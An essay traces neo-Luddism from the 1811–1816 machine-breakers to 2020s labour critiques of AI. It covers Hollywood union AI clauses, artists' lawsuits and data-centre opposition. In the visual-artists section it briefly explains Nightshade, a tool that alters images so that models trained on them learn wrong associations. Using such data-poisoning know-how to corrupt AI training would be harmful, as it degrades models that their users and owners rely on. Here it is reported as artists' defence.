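# Neo-Luddism and the Luddite revival against AI and Big Tech

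## Who were the Luddites, and what did the first neo-Luddites want?

Neo-Luddism is the view that technologies carry political interests and that people should refuse or dismantle the harmful ones. It takes its name from the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machinery between 1811 and about 1816 to defend their wages, trade customs and livelihoods. Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, named the view and set it out in 1990. In the 1990s it was mainly an ecological and spiritual critique, strongest in the United States. It returned in the 2020s as a labour critique of artificial intelligence and the companies that sell it. Both waves claim the Luddites as ancestors, but the Luddites' conduct differed from the popular account of it and, in places, from the account their admirers gave in the 1990s.

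### The revolt of 1811 to 1816

The Luddites staged three revolts in three trades, which the historian Adrian Randall (2006) treats separately in *‘Engines of Mischief’*. The revolts shared a name and a bad economy. Britain's trade war with Napoleon had led the United States to close its ports to British ships in 1809, so Yorkshire and Lancashire lost much of their export market, and poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 drove up food prices. The name came from a Nottinghamshire story about Ned Ludd, an apprentice who probably never existed. In the story, his master told him to "square his needles" (adjust his knitting frame), and he flattened the mechanism with a hammer.

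In the East Midlands, framework knitters made stockings at piece rates for merchants called hosiers, mostly on frames they rented by the week. By 1811 the hosiers were cutting the rates, and some had begun using wide frames that produced flat cloth. Workers with little training could knit this cloth, and others then cut and sewed it into cheap stockings called "cut-ups". The knitters wanted the old rates back and an end to cut-ups. In one letter, someone signing for "Genaral Lud" ordered a hosier to give out no work except at "full fashion full price and proper size", and added a drawing of a gallows.

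The Luddites objected to a particular use of the machines, not to a new invention, so they could be selective about which frames they broke. The machines smashed in Nottingham were of Elizabethan design, according to EBSCO, and knitters had long used wide frames to make pantaloons without anyone objecting. In November 1811, frame-breakers forced their way into a hosier's house at Bulwell after gunfire from inside had killed one of them. They smashed the wide frames and the furniture but left the standard frames alone. In a February 1812 letter to the government, reproduced in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, the Nottingham magistrate Robert Baker wrote that resentment of hosiers who paid below the going price was "the leading feature" and that the men seldom touched other property. When one of them took some cloth at Clifton, it was returned the next day.

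The discipline had limits. Baker admitted that he could find no motive for some of the attacks, and the same collection includes a poster offering a reward for the men who broke five frames at Lenton, all of which were working at full price. The owner's workmen signed the poster to say they had no complaint against him, though workmen may not speak freely when their employer asks them to sign.

In Yorkshire, the conflict was much closer to a fight between men and machines. Croppers finished woollen cloth by shearing off its raised nap with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. The shearing frame did the same job with less skill and threatened to end the trade altogether. Parliament had repealed the old laws protecting the croppers in 1809, so they had nobody left to appeal to, and they simply demanded that owners take the frames down. Through February and March 1812 they raided small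 workshops with great success. At Honley they smashed a shearing frame that its owner had already dismantled out of fear, but left all his hand shears undamaged. They failed against the large fortified mill at Rawfolds on 12 April, when its owner, William Cartwright, and a guard of soldiers beat them off. Two of the attackers died of their wounds. Later that month gunmen killed another mill owner, William Horsfall.

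In Lancashire and Cheshire, cotton weavers attacked steam-powered looms, but the crowds there also wanted cheaper food, and some wanted political reform. They attacked in daylight, in crowds of thousands. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that housed some 170 steam looms. Only two of the men killed that month in the fighting around a mill at Middleton were cotton workers. The others included miners, a baker and a joiner, which suggests that whole communities, not only cotton workers, had taken sides.

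The government responded with troops and executions. Frame-breaking was already punishable by up to fourteen years' transportation, and in March 1812 Parliament made it a capital crime, over the objections of Lord Byron and others. The new law failed as a tool of prosecution. Nottingham's town clerk had warned that informers would stop talking once their evidence could hang a man, and the five men convicted at the next Nottinghamshire assizes were sentenced under the old statute. The troops mattered more, and Randall cites an estimate of perhaps 35,000 soldiers and militia available by the spring, backed by spies, night arrests and probably torture. He writes that historians agree only the mass hangings of January 1813 ended the movement as a serious threat, although scattered frame-breaking returned in 1814 and 1816.

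Repression is only part of the explanation. Kevin Binfield (2004), who edited the Luddites' writings, also credits the reopening of foreign trade, some fall in food prices and some wage concessions. Within weeks of the first frame-breaking in March 1811, a public meeting of hosiers had already recommended a return to the old prices. The hosiers raised their offer in November, but nobody could make the underpaying firms comply. The knitters then turned to Parliament, collecting over 10,000 signatures in a few days for a bill to regulate the trade, but the House of Lords rejected it.

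Binfield argues that machinery was the Luddites' most accessible target, not the main threat to them, and that using the word "Luddite" outside its historical setting shows ignorance of that setting. Taken strictly, this would rule out "neo-Luddism" as a name, but it would not undermine the movement's ideas, which mostly came from elsewhere.

### The manifesto of 1990

The first neo-Luddites took their ideas from twentieth-century critics of technology. Lewis Mumford, the American historian, defined a technology as a machine together with the techniques and social organisation that make it workable. The French thinker Jacques Ellul described "technique", the search for the most efficient method in every department of life, as a system that advances on its own and that nobody controls. Jerry Mander, who wrote *Four Arguments for the Elimination of Television*, held that a technology's effects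 are built into it, so that a nuclear power plant would be dangerous, expensive and centralising even if saints ran it. Wendell Berry, a Kentucky farmer and essayist, more modestly proposed a set of tests for a new tool: it should be cheaper than the one it replaces, do clearly better work, use less energy, be repairable close to home, and disrupt nothing good that already exists, including family and community. Neil Postman's *Technopoly* (1992) described a culture that surrenders to technology by letting it determine the culture's purposes. Postman also said that technological change is "not cumulative but ecological", a remark Lionel Basney repeats in *Questioning Progress*, meaning that a new device alters everything around it.

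Glendinning cites Mumford and Mander by name in *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990). She had just finished a book about people who fell ill after exposure to asbestos, pesticides, radiation and defective contraceptives, and the manifesto is angry in the same way. It rests on three principles. First, neo-Luddites "are not anti-technology"; they oppose technologies that destroy lives and communities, and those that come from a worldview in which rationality, material acquisition and technical development are the keys to human progress. Second, all technologies are political. They are built to serve particular interests, and they don't become neutral when someone else uses them. Third, judging a technology by one's own experience of it is "dangerously limited". Someone who could not live without a word processor is leaving out the workers poisoned in electronics plants and the power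 that corporations gain from exclusive databases. Glendinning argues that people should instead ask what society as a whole gains and loses, and who bears the losses.

She then proposes dismantling six classes of technology: nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, television, electromagnetic and computer. She charges that computers cause disease and death in their manufacture and use, strengthen centralised political power, and remove people from direct experience of life. She favours instead community-scale solar, wind and water power, organic methods in areas from farming to medicine, techniques for resolving conflict, and "decentralized social technologies" that encourage participation. She argues that the people who use a technology should create it, on a scale they can understand, and that it should be flexible enough to leave no irreversible mark.

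"Not anti-technology" is logically consistent with that list, because someone can reject six kinds of technology without rejecting all of it, and on Mumford's broad definition a village water scheme is as much a technology as a reactor is. But the six classes are very wide. Read literally, "chemical technologies" covers most of modern medicine and materials, and "electromagnetic technologies" covers radio and arguably anything with an electric motor. A wind turbine generates electricity by electromagnetic induction, and solar cells are made by chemical processing, so unless Glendinning had windmills and sun-warmed houses in mind, her second list depends on things condemned in her first. She also gives no evidence for her medical claims, such as the claim that electromagnetic radiation causes stress and disease.

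Glendinning's principles also do not fully support her programme. If the problem with a technology is the interest it serves, different people might build a different version for different ends, and poisoned workers are a reason to clean up the factory. Only the charge about direct experience applies to computers regardless of how they are made or who owns them. To get from "computers serve the powerful" to "dismantle computers", Glendinning needs Mander's premise that a technology's effects are built in, which is much more controversial than the claim that technologies are political. The Nottingham knitters did not hold that premise; they tolerated the wide frame for pantaloons and broke it for stockings. Berry's tests are closer to the knitters' practice because they apply to one tool at a time.

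Not every neo-Luddite denied being against technology. Basney, a sympathetic observer, insists that nobody in the movement is, since that would mean being against pencils. But John Davis, the editor of the journal *Wild Earth*, was inclined to think that technology is inherently evil, a view he said he spread by e-mail and laser printer. Critics took the programme literally. In a 1995 *Wired* piece logged by Elon University, the columnist Jon Katz called the idea that anyone could or would dismantle all the new machinery "the silliest kind of sophistry".

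### Kirkpatrick Sale and the Second Luddite Congress

Kirkpatrick Sale gave neo-Luddism a history in *Rebels Against the Future* (1995). Most of the book retells the Luddite revolt of 1811 to 1813, and the rest applies it to what Sale calls the second Industrial Revolution, of computers and the global economy. Sale was also a performer, known for smashing a computer with a sledgehammer. Glendinning (2012) recalls that the bombing campaign of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, brought the book extra attention. She and Sale planned to put on a play called *Interview with a Luddite*.

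In his chapter *The Neo-Luddites*, Sale arranges the opponents of modern technology along a spectrum. It begins with injured consumers and workers, organised in perhaps three dozen national groups in the United States, such as the Asbestos Victims of America. Next are citizens who fear a technology that hasn't harmed them, such as the anti-nuclear movement, the most successful of these, and campaigns against single projects such as supersonic airliners. Sale also gives considerable attention to farmers and villagers abroad. In October 1993, half a million people demonstrated against new world trade rules in the Indian state of Karnataka. Further along the spectrum, saboteurs from the radical environmental group Earth First! disabled logging machinery and drove spikes into trees, and a 1990 estimate put the damage at $20–30 million a year. The spectrum ends with a few dozen intellectuals who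 accept the Luddite name, many of them in a circle that the Foundation for Deep Ecology gathered in San Francisco in 1993.

Sale's spectrum is probably too broad. French farmers burning tyres over subsidies did not think of themselves as followers of Ned Ludd, and much of the "movement" exists only because Sale has put these people on one list. He partly concedes this when he quotes a Russian scholar's estimate that 50 to 100 million people worldwide reject the technocratic outlook, and adds that nobody can say whether the figure is valid.

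Workers displaced by automation hardly appear in Sale's chapter, though he writes that one would expect them to stand near the saboteurs. He finds no concerted attack on the machines of the computer age, even among the six million Americans who lost their jobs between 1988 and 1993. He finds only isolated incidents: a year of sabotage on a new General Motors assembly line at Lordstown, Ohio, and the *Washington Post* pressmen who wrecked their presses in 1975 when computerised typesetting threatened their jobs. Unions mostly bargained over the terms of automation. The longshoremen accepted container shipping, which cut their workforce by 90 per cent, in return for guaranteed wages for life, and their leaders later called the deal a mistake. In Australia and Britain, unions won at most a short moratorium on new computer systems.

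So the revival of the 1990s lacked the group that had made up the original movement. Sale acknowledges that few of his self-described neo-Luddites faced any immediate threat to their livelihoods, and his priorities reflect this. In a long note on computers, he lists job losses and deskilling (redesigning work so that it needs less skill, which makes workers cheaper and easier to replace) among the lesser complaints. The "fatal flaws" he sees are that computers in corporate hands speed the world toward inequality and ecological collapse, and that they come between human beings and nature.

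The movement's one large gathering, the Second Luddite Congress, met from 13 to 15 April 1996 in an 1878 Quaker meetinghouse at Barnesville, Ohio. Its host was the Center for Plain Living, run by Scott Savage, a Quaker who had given up his television, computer and car. (By Basney's account, there had been no first congress, only a gathering of perhaps a thousand people at Stockport in April 1812 who planned to meet again.) About 350 people came to the opening, according to Friends Journal (1996), a Quaker magazine, while Basney counts 250 delegates. They included Amish and Mennonite farmers, pagans, deep ecologists, lawyers and engineers, and most arrived by car. Sale gave the keynote address, and other speakers included the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the Amish farmer David Kline. There were no microphones or cameras, and an artist drew the speakers in pen and ink.

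The weekend began with arguments. Joshua Glenn (1996) reported in *Beardless in Barnesville* that the audience grilled Sale about the machines he had used to write and publish his books, while political activists mocked the do-it-yourselfers and city people scoffed at farmers. Glenn thought they all shared a fear of hypocrisy. Tempers cooled on the second day after two hours of mostly silent Quaker worship. But drafting a "Statement of Means" revived the argument, and one delegate asked whether nonviolence could include wrecking the machines that clear-cut virgin forest.

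The summary statements that Friends Journal printed from the opening sessions leave little room for that. The delegates called modern technology "out of control", honoured the concerns of the original Luddites and rejected their violence. Their recommendations were domestic: giving up television, driving less or not at all, eating local food, caring for some land "even if only a flower box", educating children at home and supporting the public library. They wanted livelihoods free from corporate control, but they addressed no demands to employers or legislatures, whereas the knitters of 1812 had addressed both. In E Magazine's *Plain and Simple*, Nancy Jack Todd, vice president of an ecological design firm, objected that the thing to oppose was the power concentrated in transnational corporations and their links with government, "not technology".

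### The thousand-dollar bet

Sale did make one checkable claim, a prediction in his book that industrial civilisation would crumble under its own excesses within a few decades if resistance did not bring it down. Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, pressed him on it in a 1995 interview, and Sale said he was sure enough to have suggested to his daughters that having children would be a mistake. According to the transcript kept by Elon University, Kelly pulled out a cheque for $1,000 and bet that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to a convergence of three disasters. These were a worldwide collapse of currencies, serious fighting between rich and poor, and sizeable environmental catastrophes. Sale wrote a matching cheque, and William Patrick, who had edited books by both men, held the money.

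In *Concluding our 25-year Bet* (2021), Kelly quotes Sale's description of each disaster. Sale predicted that the dollar, the yen and the mark would be worthless, in a slump many times worse than that of 1930. The poor, perhaps a fifth of society, would rebel, and poor nations would rise against rich ones. The ozone hole would make Australia unlivable, and new diseases released by deforestation would do the same to sub-Saharan Africa.

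Patrick ruled on the last day of 2020. He gave Kelly the economic round without much hesitation, because the Dow Jones index had recently reached 30,000 and the main currencies were sound. He gave Sale the environmental round because, after that year's fires, storms and record heat, he found it hard to deny that the world was at least "close to" disaster. He called the round on war between rich and poor a toss-up with an edge to Sale, weighing the rise of a middle class in China and India against terrorism, riots and armed Trump supporters. Sale needed to win all three rounds because he had bet that the disasters would converge, so Patrick declared Kelly the winner but called the result "a squeaker".

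Sale refused to concede. "I cannot accept that I lost," he told *Wired*, arguing that the trajectory of disasters had brought the world much closer to his prediction than to Kelly's. Kelly replied that it had been a gentleman's bet and that Sale could only be classed as a cad. *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad*, a post by the blogger Rad Geek (2021), quotes both remarks. Rad Geek likes Sale as a thinker but finds even Patrick's ruling too kind to him, and argues that Sale lost all three rounds by the standards he set in 1995. Some 25 million people were living in Australia and more than 1.3 billion in Africa, and no war between rich and poor had brought industrial society close to collapse.

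That is the better reading. Patrick scored the bet as close because of the word "close", which Kelly came to regret as a poor choice for a wager, not because anything in Sale's description had come true. Sale's appeal to a trajectory also changes the question from where the world stood in 2020 to where it was heading. Kelly offered him a new bet on that later question, double or nothing on the following 25 years, and Sale did not take it up.

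The bet tested a forecast of general collapse by a fixed date, and the forecast failed. That counts against Sale as a prophet and against anyone who argues for refusing technology because ruin is imminent. The bet did not test Glendinning's principle that technologies serve particular interests, or the older complaint that a machine can ruin the people who work beside it. The croppers lost their trade while the country grew richer, so they too would have lost a bet on terms like Kelly's. Kelly's win is also weak evidence for his own optimism, because he would have won on any outcome short of a triple catastrophe, whatever had caused it. Even the round that went to Sale had little to do with computers. When Patrick awarded it, he wrote that old industrial technology was far more responsible for environmental damage than information technology, which he thought might be the only hope of a solution.

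## What do today's labour Luddites argue about AI and Big Tech, and what have they won?

The writers who took up the Luddite name in the 2020s mostly want to change who controls computers, whereas the neo-Luddites of the 1990s wanted to dismantle them. Writers in this newer strand, labour Luddism, focus on who owns a machine and what it does to the people who work with it, which puts them closer to the Nottingham knitters than to Glendinning's manifesto. They can also point to workers who believe a machine threatens their living now, which Sale mostly could not do.

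### Merchant's parallel between factory owners and platforms

The best-known statement of the argument is *Blood in the Machine* (2023) by Brian Merchant, then a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times. He retells the Luddite revolt alongside the stories of today's gig drivers and warehouse workers.

Merchant begins with the working life that the factories replaced. Cloth workers had set their own pace in small workshops at home, as a review on Resilience describes it, and custom largely governed their pay and the standard for decent cloth. The first factory owners grew rich by ignoring those customs, among them Richard Arkwright, a former barber who filled his cotton mills with children. Merchant told the writer Douglas Rushkoff, in *What Would Luddites Say About Waymo Cars?*, that Arkwright succeeded through his willingness to "corrode norms and standards" rather than through brilliance.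 Machines made this possible because an owner with power looms could replace skilled weavers with low-paid factory hands and sell a worse product, as Hsu (2023) explains in a review for New Scientist. The workers spent years trying other remedies before they turned to machine-breaking, which worked for a time. Some owners were frightened enough to drop their plans for automation, according to a review on Portside.

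Merchant sees Uber, Amazon and Instacart doing the same thing. Uber classed its drivers as independent contractors, which let it avoid minimum-wage and overtime rules, and its software sets fares and assigns rides, so drivers have no foreman to argue with. Merchant calls such a platform a "psychic factory". He insists that robots cannot take anyone's job, because only managers and executives can decide to replace people. Surkiewicz quotes this passage at length in *Blood in the Machine/The Origins of the Rebellion Against Big Tech*. If Merchant is right, workers should fight over who makes that decision, and smashing or banning machines is at most a means to that end.

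Some of the resemblance between the Luddites and today's workers comes from Merchant's choice of words. Business Standard's *The Luddites of Big Tech*, a sympathetic review, points out that he calls mill owners "tech titans" who "disrupt" an industry, and that nobody used the word "automation" before the 1940s. According to CPA Canada's *Rage against the machine*, Merchant holds that the Luddites hated the factories, not the machines, but this is a poor fit for the Nottingham knitters, who mostly worked at home or in small shops on rented frames. Those knitters may be a closer precedent for gig drivers, who also pay to keep up their equipment and take whatever piece rate the company offers. An Uber driver also does much the same work as a taxi driver did, since Uber changed the terms of the job without automating the driving.

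The croppers are a harder case for Merchant's claim that owners, not technology, take jobs. A shearing frame needed fewer and less skilled workers whoever owned it, so a croppers' cooperative that bought one would still have had too many croppers. Control would have let them decide how fast to introduce the frame and how to share the gains. That would have been valuable, but it would not have saved the trade. Merchant is right that owners decide whether to automate, but his claim leaves out that some machines give them a much stronger reason to do so than others.

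Generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) raises the croppers' problem again, and Merchant has applied his argument to it in his newsletter, also called *Blood in the Machine*. "The AI jobs crisis is here, now", from May 2025, discusses the language-learning company Duolingo, which had cut contract writers and translators and declared itself "AI-first". Merchant described the crisis as a series of decisions by managers who want lower labour costs and more control. The next month he began "AI Killed My Job", a series of workers' own accounts. In the August 2025 instalment on translators, many said they had been offered lower rates to correct machine output instead of translating. This is the kind of deskilling the knitters complained about, and it can happen long before a job disappears. The accounts show how AI is degrading some jobs, but they can't be used to estimate how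 many, because the contributors chose to write in.

Merchant (2026) describes a wider revolt in *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses*, a post of 27 August. He groups the opposition to data centres with anger at Flock's surveillance cameras and Meta's camera glasses, and accuses the industry of being in denial about all of it. He thinks better advertising would not have helped AI companies much, because people object to what the companies are doing.

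### Mueller's case against full automation

Gavin Mueller, a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam, wrote *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) to turn Marxists into Luddites and critics of technology into Marxists. The first aim is more unusual, because many Marxists have held that capitalism builds the productive machinery that workers will later inherit. Lenin, for example, wanted Soviet industry to adopt the time-and-motion methods of the American engineer Frederick Taylor. Mueller replies that owners develop machinery partly to discipline workers, so some of that discipline remains no matter who inherits the machinery.

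He relies here on the idea of deskilling, which the American Marxist Harry Braverman developed in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Skilled workers know things about the job that their managers don't, which gives them bargaining power when they slow down or walk out. They lose that power if a manager breaks the job into simple steps and builds the knowledge into a machine. An owner might therefore want the machine even when it saves little money.

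Mueller's other main claim is that workers become a united class by fighting together against machines. His first example is the Luddites, because men in different trades and counties all signed themselves General Ludd. He also discusses the American coal miners who struck in 1949–50 as new mining machines were coming in, and Black car workers in Detroit who said that what their employers called automation really meant working fewer people harder. Sale found only isolated incidents of workplace sabotage, but Mueller finds a long tradition because he counts slowdowns, unofficial strikes and other everyday resistance.

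Mueller would rather slow technological change down, which puts him at odds with socialists who welcome automation. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams demanded full automation and a basic income in *Inventing the Future* (2015), and Aaron Bastani promised abundance for everyone in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). Mueller's best objection is that workers would need a great deal of power to make owners share the proceeds of automation, and automation under the present owners takes that power away first.

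Bastani's side can fairly answer that some work is miserable and that nobody should have to preserve it for the sake of solidarity. Mueller's examples also favour his case. Workers have often defended their skills against other workers, and many craft unions kept out women, Black workers and the untrained. The Nottingham knitters who complained about cut-ups were partly complaining about the people with little training who made them.

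### Sadowski, Ongweso and *This Machine Kills*

In *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025), Jathan Sadowski, who teaches at Monash University in Melbourne, thinks a critic of technology has to be both a mechanic and a Luddite. The mechanic knows how a machine works, while the Luddite knows why somebody built it, whom it serves and when to break it. A mechanic with no politics will keep a harmful system running smoothly, and a Luddite who doesn't understand the system may attack the wrong part of it or believe its sellers' claims about what it can do.

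As a mechanic, he looks for the people inside an AI system, such as those who label its training data and correct its mistakes. He had earlier coined the term "Potemkin AI" for services that pass off hidden human labour as software. As a Luddite, he asks why investors put so much money into AI, and answers that they dream of a machine that produces value without workers, which he considers as hopeless as perpetual motion. His argument depends on how much hidden human labour AI needs, though, and that can change. If AI comes to need much less of it, owners get closer to their dream, and the case against AI has to rest on whom it serves.

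Since 2020 Sadowski has co-hosted the podcast *This Machine Kills* with the technology journalist Edward Ongweso Jr. They examine who funds particular companies and technologies, and Ongweso also writes about venture capitalists, who decide which technologies get built long before workers or customers have a say. The podcast has given labour Luddites a regular forum and a shared vocabulary, but unlike a union, neither it nor the books can make an employer do anything.

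### What the Hollywood writers won

Members of the Writers Guild of America went on strike on 2 May 2023 and stayed out until late September, when the Guild reached a deal with the AMPTP, the studios' bargaining body. Merchant wrote in his newspaper column that this had been the first workplace battle between humans and AI, and that the humans had won.

The Guild had made three demands about AI, which the law firm McGuireWoods lists: AI could not write or rewrite scripts, studios could not use its output as source material, and nobody could train AI on writers' work. It won the second. On the first it won something narrower than it sounds, and on the third it only kept its right to sue. The full clause, reprinted in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023), comes to this:

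| | A studio may not | A studio may still |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-written scripts** | use them to reduce a writer's pay, credit or rights | generate them and hire a writer to rewrite them |
| **Disclosure** | give a writer AI text without saying so | use AI in-house without telling individual writers |
| **Writers' tools** | require a writer to use a program that writes script material | refuse a writer permission to use one, or require other AI tools, such as a plagiarism detector |
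| **Training** | (nothing agreed) | train AI on scripts, unless a court or arbitrator rules against it |

Under the Guild's contract, a studio can generate as many scripts with AI as it likes, but they do not count as "literary material", the category that earns pay and credit, because the contract defines a writer as a person. The Guild's summary of the deal states this definition in words that read like a ban: AI "can't write or rewrite literary material".

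Studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original screenplay, so they could have saved money by generating a bad first draft with AI and hiring a writer to fix it. The Writers Guild's 2023 contract removes most of that saving. A writer who gets an AI draft must receive at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra payment due to a writer who starts with no assigned material. The AI draft also cannot reduce the writer's credit. The Nottingham knitters wanted a full price for their work too, but had no way to enforce it. The Guild can take a studio that breaks the contract to arbitration.

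Still, these clauses govern what studios pay writers and do not guarantee that a studio will hire one. The same contract protects the number of jobs more directly by setting minimum sizes for television writing staffs. Whether AI companies may train their models on writers' work also remained unsettled. In December 2024 the Guild wrote to the heads of seven studios asking them to stop AI companies' "theft" of writers' work, and in October 2026 it was still supporting lawsuits brought by others over training, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*.

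The Writers Guild's 2026 contract, which runs to May 2030, keeps every AI term from 2023 and adds one. If a studio licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system, it must notify the Guild in writing, and the Guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. Writers get no veto and no guaranteed share. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the Guild's summary "fairly light" on AI. The Guild's health fund was a more pressing problem for the negotiators, who secured at least $321 million in extra contributions to it. Members approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the WGA (2026).

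The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, which had also struck in 2023, won more. Much of its 2026 agreement, summarised in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), concerns digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of real performers. Studios could previously use a replica to dub an actor into another language without consent, but they will need it for films and shows that begin shooting from July 2027. An actor who supplies a ready-made replica must now receive at least the day rate, and residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would earn them. Studios also may not use a replica to get around a strike if its use requires the actor's consent and the actor could have refused to work.

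"Synthetics", AI characters based on no identifiable actor, were harder to bargain over. Observers had expected the union to demand that studios pay into a fund whatever a human would have earned, a proposal nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that studio sources called this a nonstarter. The studios agreed instead not to put a synthetic in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor. They must notify the union and bargain first, and if they break the rules, an arbitrator can award more than the human would have been paid. Nobody defined "significant additional value", so the strength of the protection will depend on how the first few arbitrators interpret it. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this uncertainty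 will itself deter studios. The delay may deter them too, since he expects each dispute to take about a month.

The actors ratified the deal in June with 91.42 per cent in favour, on a turnout of about 19 per cent (Dalton, 2026, *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). Neither union struck in 2026. Unlike freelance translators, both unions are well organised and bargain with a small group of employers who need them.

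### Visual artists

Most illustrators are freelancers too, so they have used lawsuits, protests and technical sabotage. In December 2022 artists filled the portfolio site ArtStation with "No AI" images. The next month Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI and other image-generator companies for training on their work without permission, and in August 2024 a judge let their main copyright claims go ahead. Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago built two free tools for artists. Glaze makes faint changes to a picture so that an AI model misreads its style, while Nightshade makes the picture harmful to train on. A model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs may start drawing cats instead. Nightshade is perhaps the closest the revival has come to the original Luddites' frame-breaking. But it only affects future training, and other researchers have since found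 ways to remove such protections.

### The revolt against data centres

The people who have held up the most AI investment live near planned data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, and most are not defending their jobs. The main count of their efforts comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs that sells reports on the political risks of building. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered about two years to early 2025 and found 142 activist groups in 24 states. Its *Q1 2026* report counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, blocked or delayed in three months. By then there were 833 groups in 49 states.

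The second quarter of 2026 was quieter, with 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). That was still more than half of the large projects Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. The number of groups barely changed, at 843, so the rapid growth in new groups may be over.

"Blocked or delayed" covers very different outcomes. In the first report, opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed the other $46 billion, and a delayed data centre may well open a year later. A company that sells risk reports has some reason to count generously. But the political results do not depend on its dollar figures. New York's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large new data centres in June 2026, and Maine had come within one House vote of its own. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists places that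 acted before anyone had proposed a project. Independence County in Arkansas, worried about its water supply, banned data centres through 2031. Seventeen ballot measures went forward in the 2026 election cycle, and both Republican and Democratic states passed restrictions.

Data Center Watch found from the start that opponents' motives were mostly local: electricity bills, water, noise and property values. Jobs are rarely among them, and construction unions have often supported the projects because their members build them. But Selinger and Ramjee (2026), in *Americans Shrugged Off Surveillance. Then Came Flock and Data Centers*, argue that opponents share a sense that powerful people are imposing AI on them without asking. Merchant made the same complaint about control, though he had workers in mind rather than residents and ratepayers. It also helps opponents that a data centre, unlike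 an AI model, needs a permit from local elected officials.

These opponents rarely seem to call themselves Luddites. The organisers quoted in *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) talk about power prices and water scarcity, and one describes a fight of "David versus Goliath". The comparison with the Luddites comes mainly from outside admirers like Merchant. Critics make a similar charge without using the name. President Trump said that communities opposing data centres want to be "backwards and poor", according to *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026). Even politicians who share much of the critique reject the label. In May 2026 Senator Chris Murphy told graduates at Wesleyan University that the economy rewards companies for making a profit efficiently and not for how they treat their workers, but he was quick to assure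 them, "I'm not a Luddite", according to Salon.

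## Where do neo-Luddites divide over personal refusal, extinction risk and violence?

Neo-Luddites disagree about whether personal refusal achieves much, whether AI could kill everyone, and what opponents of a technology may do to the machines and the people behind them. Some people who take the Luddite name start with their own habits. A teenager who thinks her smartphone is ruining her life can't bargain with an employer, as Hollywood's unions did, or contest a permit, as opponents of data centres did, but she can put the phone away. Others think this kind of refusal changes very little.

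### The Luddite Club

Logan Lane, a high-school student in Brooklyn, deleted her social media accounts, gave up her smartphone and founded the Luddite Club. It had 16 members when Chalkbeat's *The anti-social network* (2022) described it, and some had switched to flip phones. The members met at weekends in Prospect Park, where they sketched, read Dostoyevsky and Vonnegut, and complained about TikTok. Vadukul, whose New York Times article made the club famous that year, went back two years later to see whether the members had kept it up.

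By then the club had a website, a print-only newsletter, and offshoots in cities from Seattle to West Palm Beach. *The Luddite Club Promotes Healthy Alternatives to Social Media* reports that about two dozen students at Pomona College were meeting every Friday to play cards and guitars. But the original chapter had died out soon after the press attention, which its members said had ruined its credibility at school. A chapter at another Brooklyn school was thriving, though its members told Gothamist that many students walked past their recruiting table without noticing it.

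The founders found it harder to refuse smartphones once they left home. Lola Shub went back to one "pretty much the day I started college" and admitted that she enjoyed some of it. Biruk Watling kept her flip phone but also bought an Android, mostly to call an Uber home from parties in abandoned buildings. Lane held out, took an internship with a company that makes a minimalist phone, and said she dreamed of having no phone at all.

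Glendinning warned in 1990 that judging a technology by one's own experience leaves out what other people gain and lose. The club began with this kind of judgement. Lane's misery on Instagram is a good reason for her to leave, but it is little help in working out who else the company harms or what anyone should do about it. Her later aims were broader. The newsletter celebrated the US Surgeon General's call for warning labels on social media, and Lane planned a trip to Seine-Port, a French town that was trying to ban smartphones.

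The members' later lives also support Glendinning's argument in a way she did not spell out. Colleges now assume that every student can scan a QR code and approve a login on a phone, so other people's decisions to own smartphones make life harder for a student who refuses one. A club makes refusal easier while its members see each other every day. It can't do much for a nineteen-year-old who needs a ride home at three in the morning, because getting one requires either a smartphone or a different transport system.

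### Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine*

Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and essayist who lives on a smallholding in the west of Ireland, opposes much more than the smartphone. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he uses "the Machine" to mean the combination of money, state power and technology that, in his view, uproots people and recognises no limits. He takes much of this from Mumford and Ellul, who also influenced the neo-Luddites of the 1990s. He admires the original Luddites as "reactionary radicals" who fought an economic revolution to keep a way of life.

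Kingsnorth's ecological objections come from his years as an activist. He joined the British road protests of the 1990s but later broke with mainstream environmentalism, which he thought had given up defending wild places to focus on carbon emissions. He objected to covering moors with wind turbines so that industrial society could carry on as before, whereas Glendinning listed wind power among her good technologies.

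Kingsnorth's deeper objection is religious. He joined the Orthodox Church in 2021, and he argues that the West lost its sacred order when it abandoned Christianity and that the Machine has taken its place. He says older societies rested on people, place, prayer and the past, while modern society offers science, the self, sex and the screen. He takes seriously the idea that a spiritual force, possibly a demonic one, is entering the world through AI. No evidence could settle that claim, and readers who don't share his faith have little reason to accept it, but the ecological argument doesn't depend on it.

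Kingsnorth's practical advice is ascetic. A "raw" ascetic leaves the technological world altogether, while a "cooked" one stays in it but sets firm limits. Kingsnorth places himself in the second group. He has no smartphone and refuses to write with AI, but he first published much of his book as an online newsletter.

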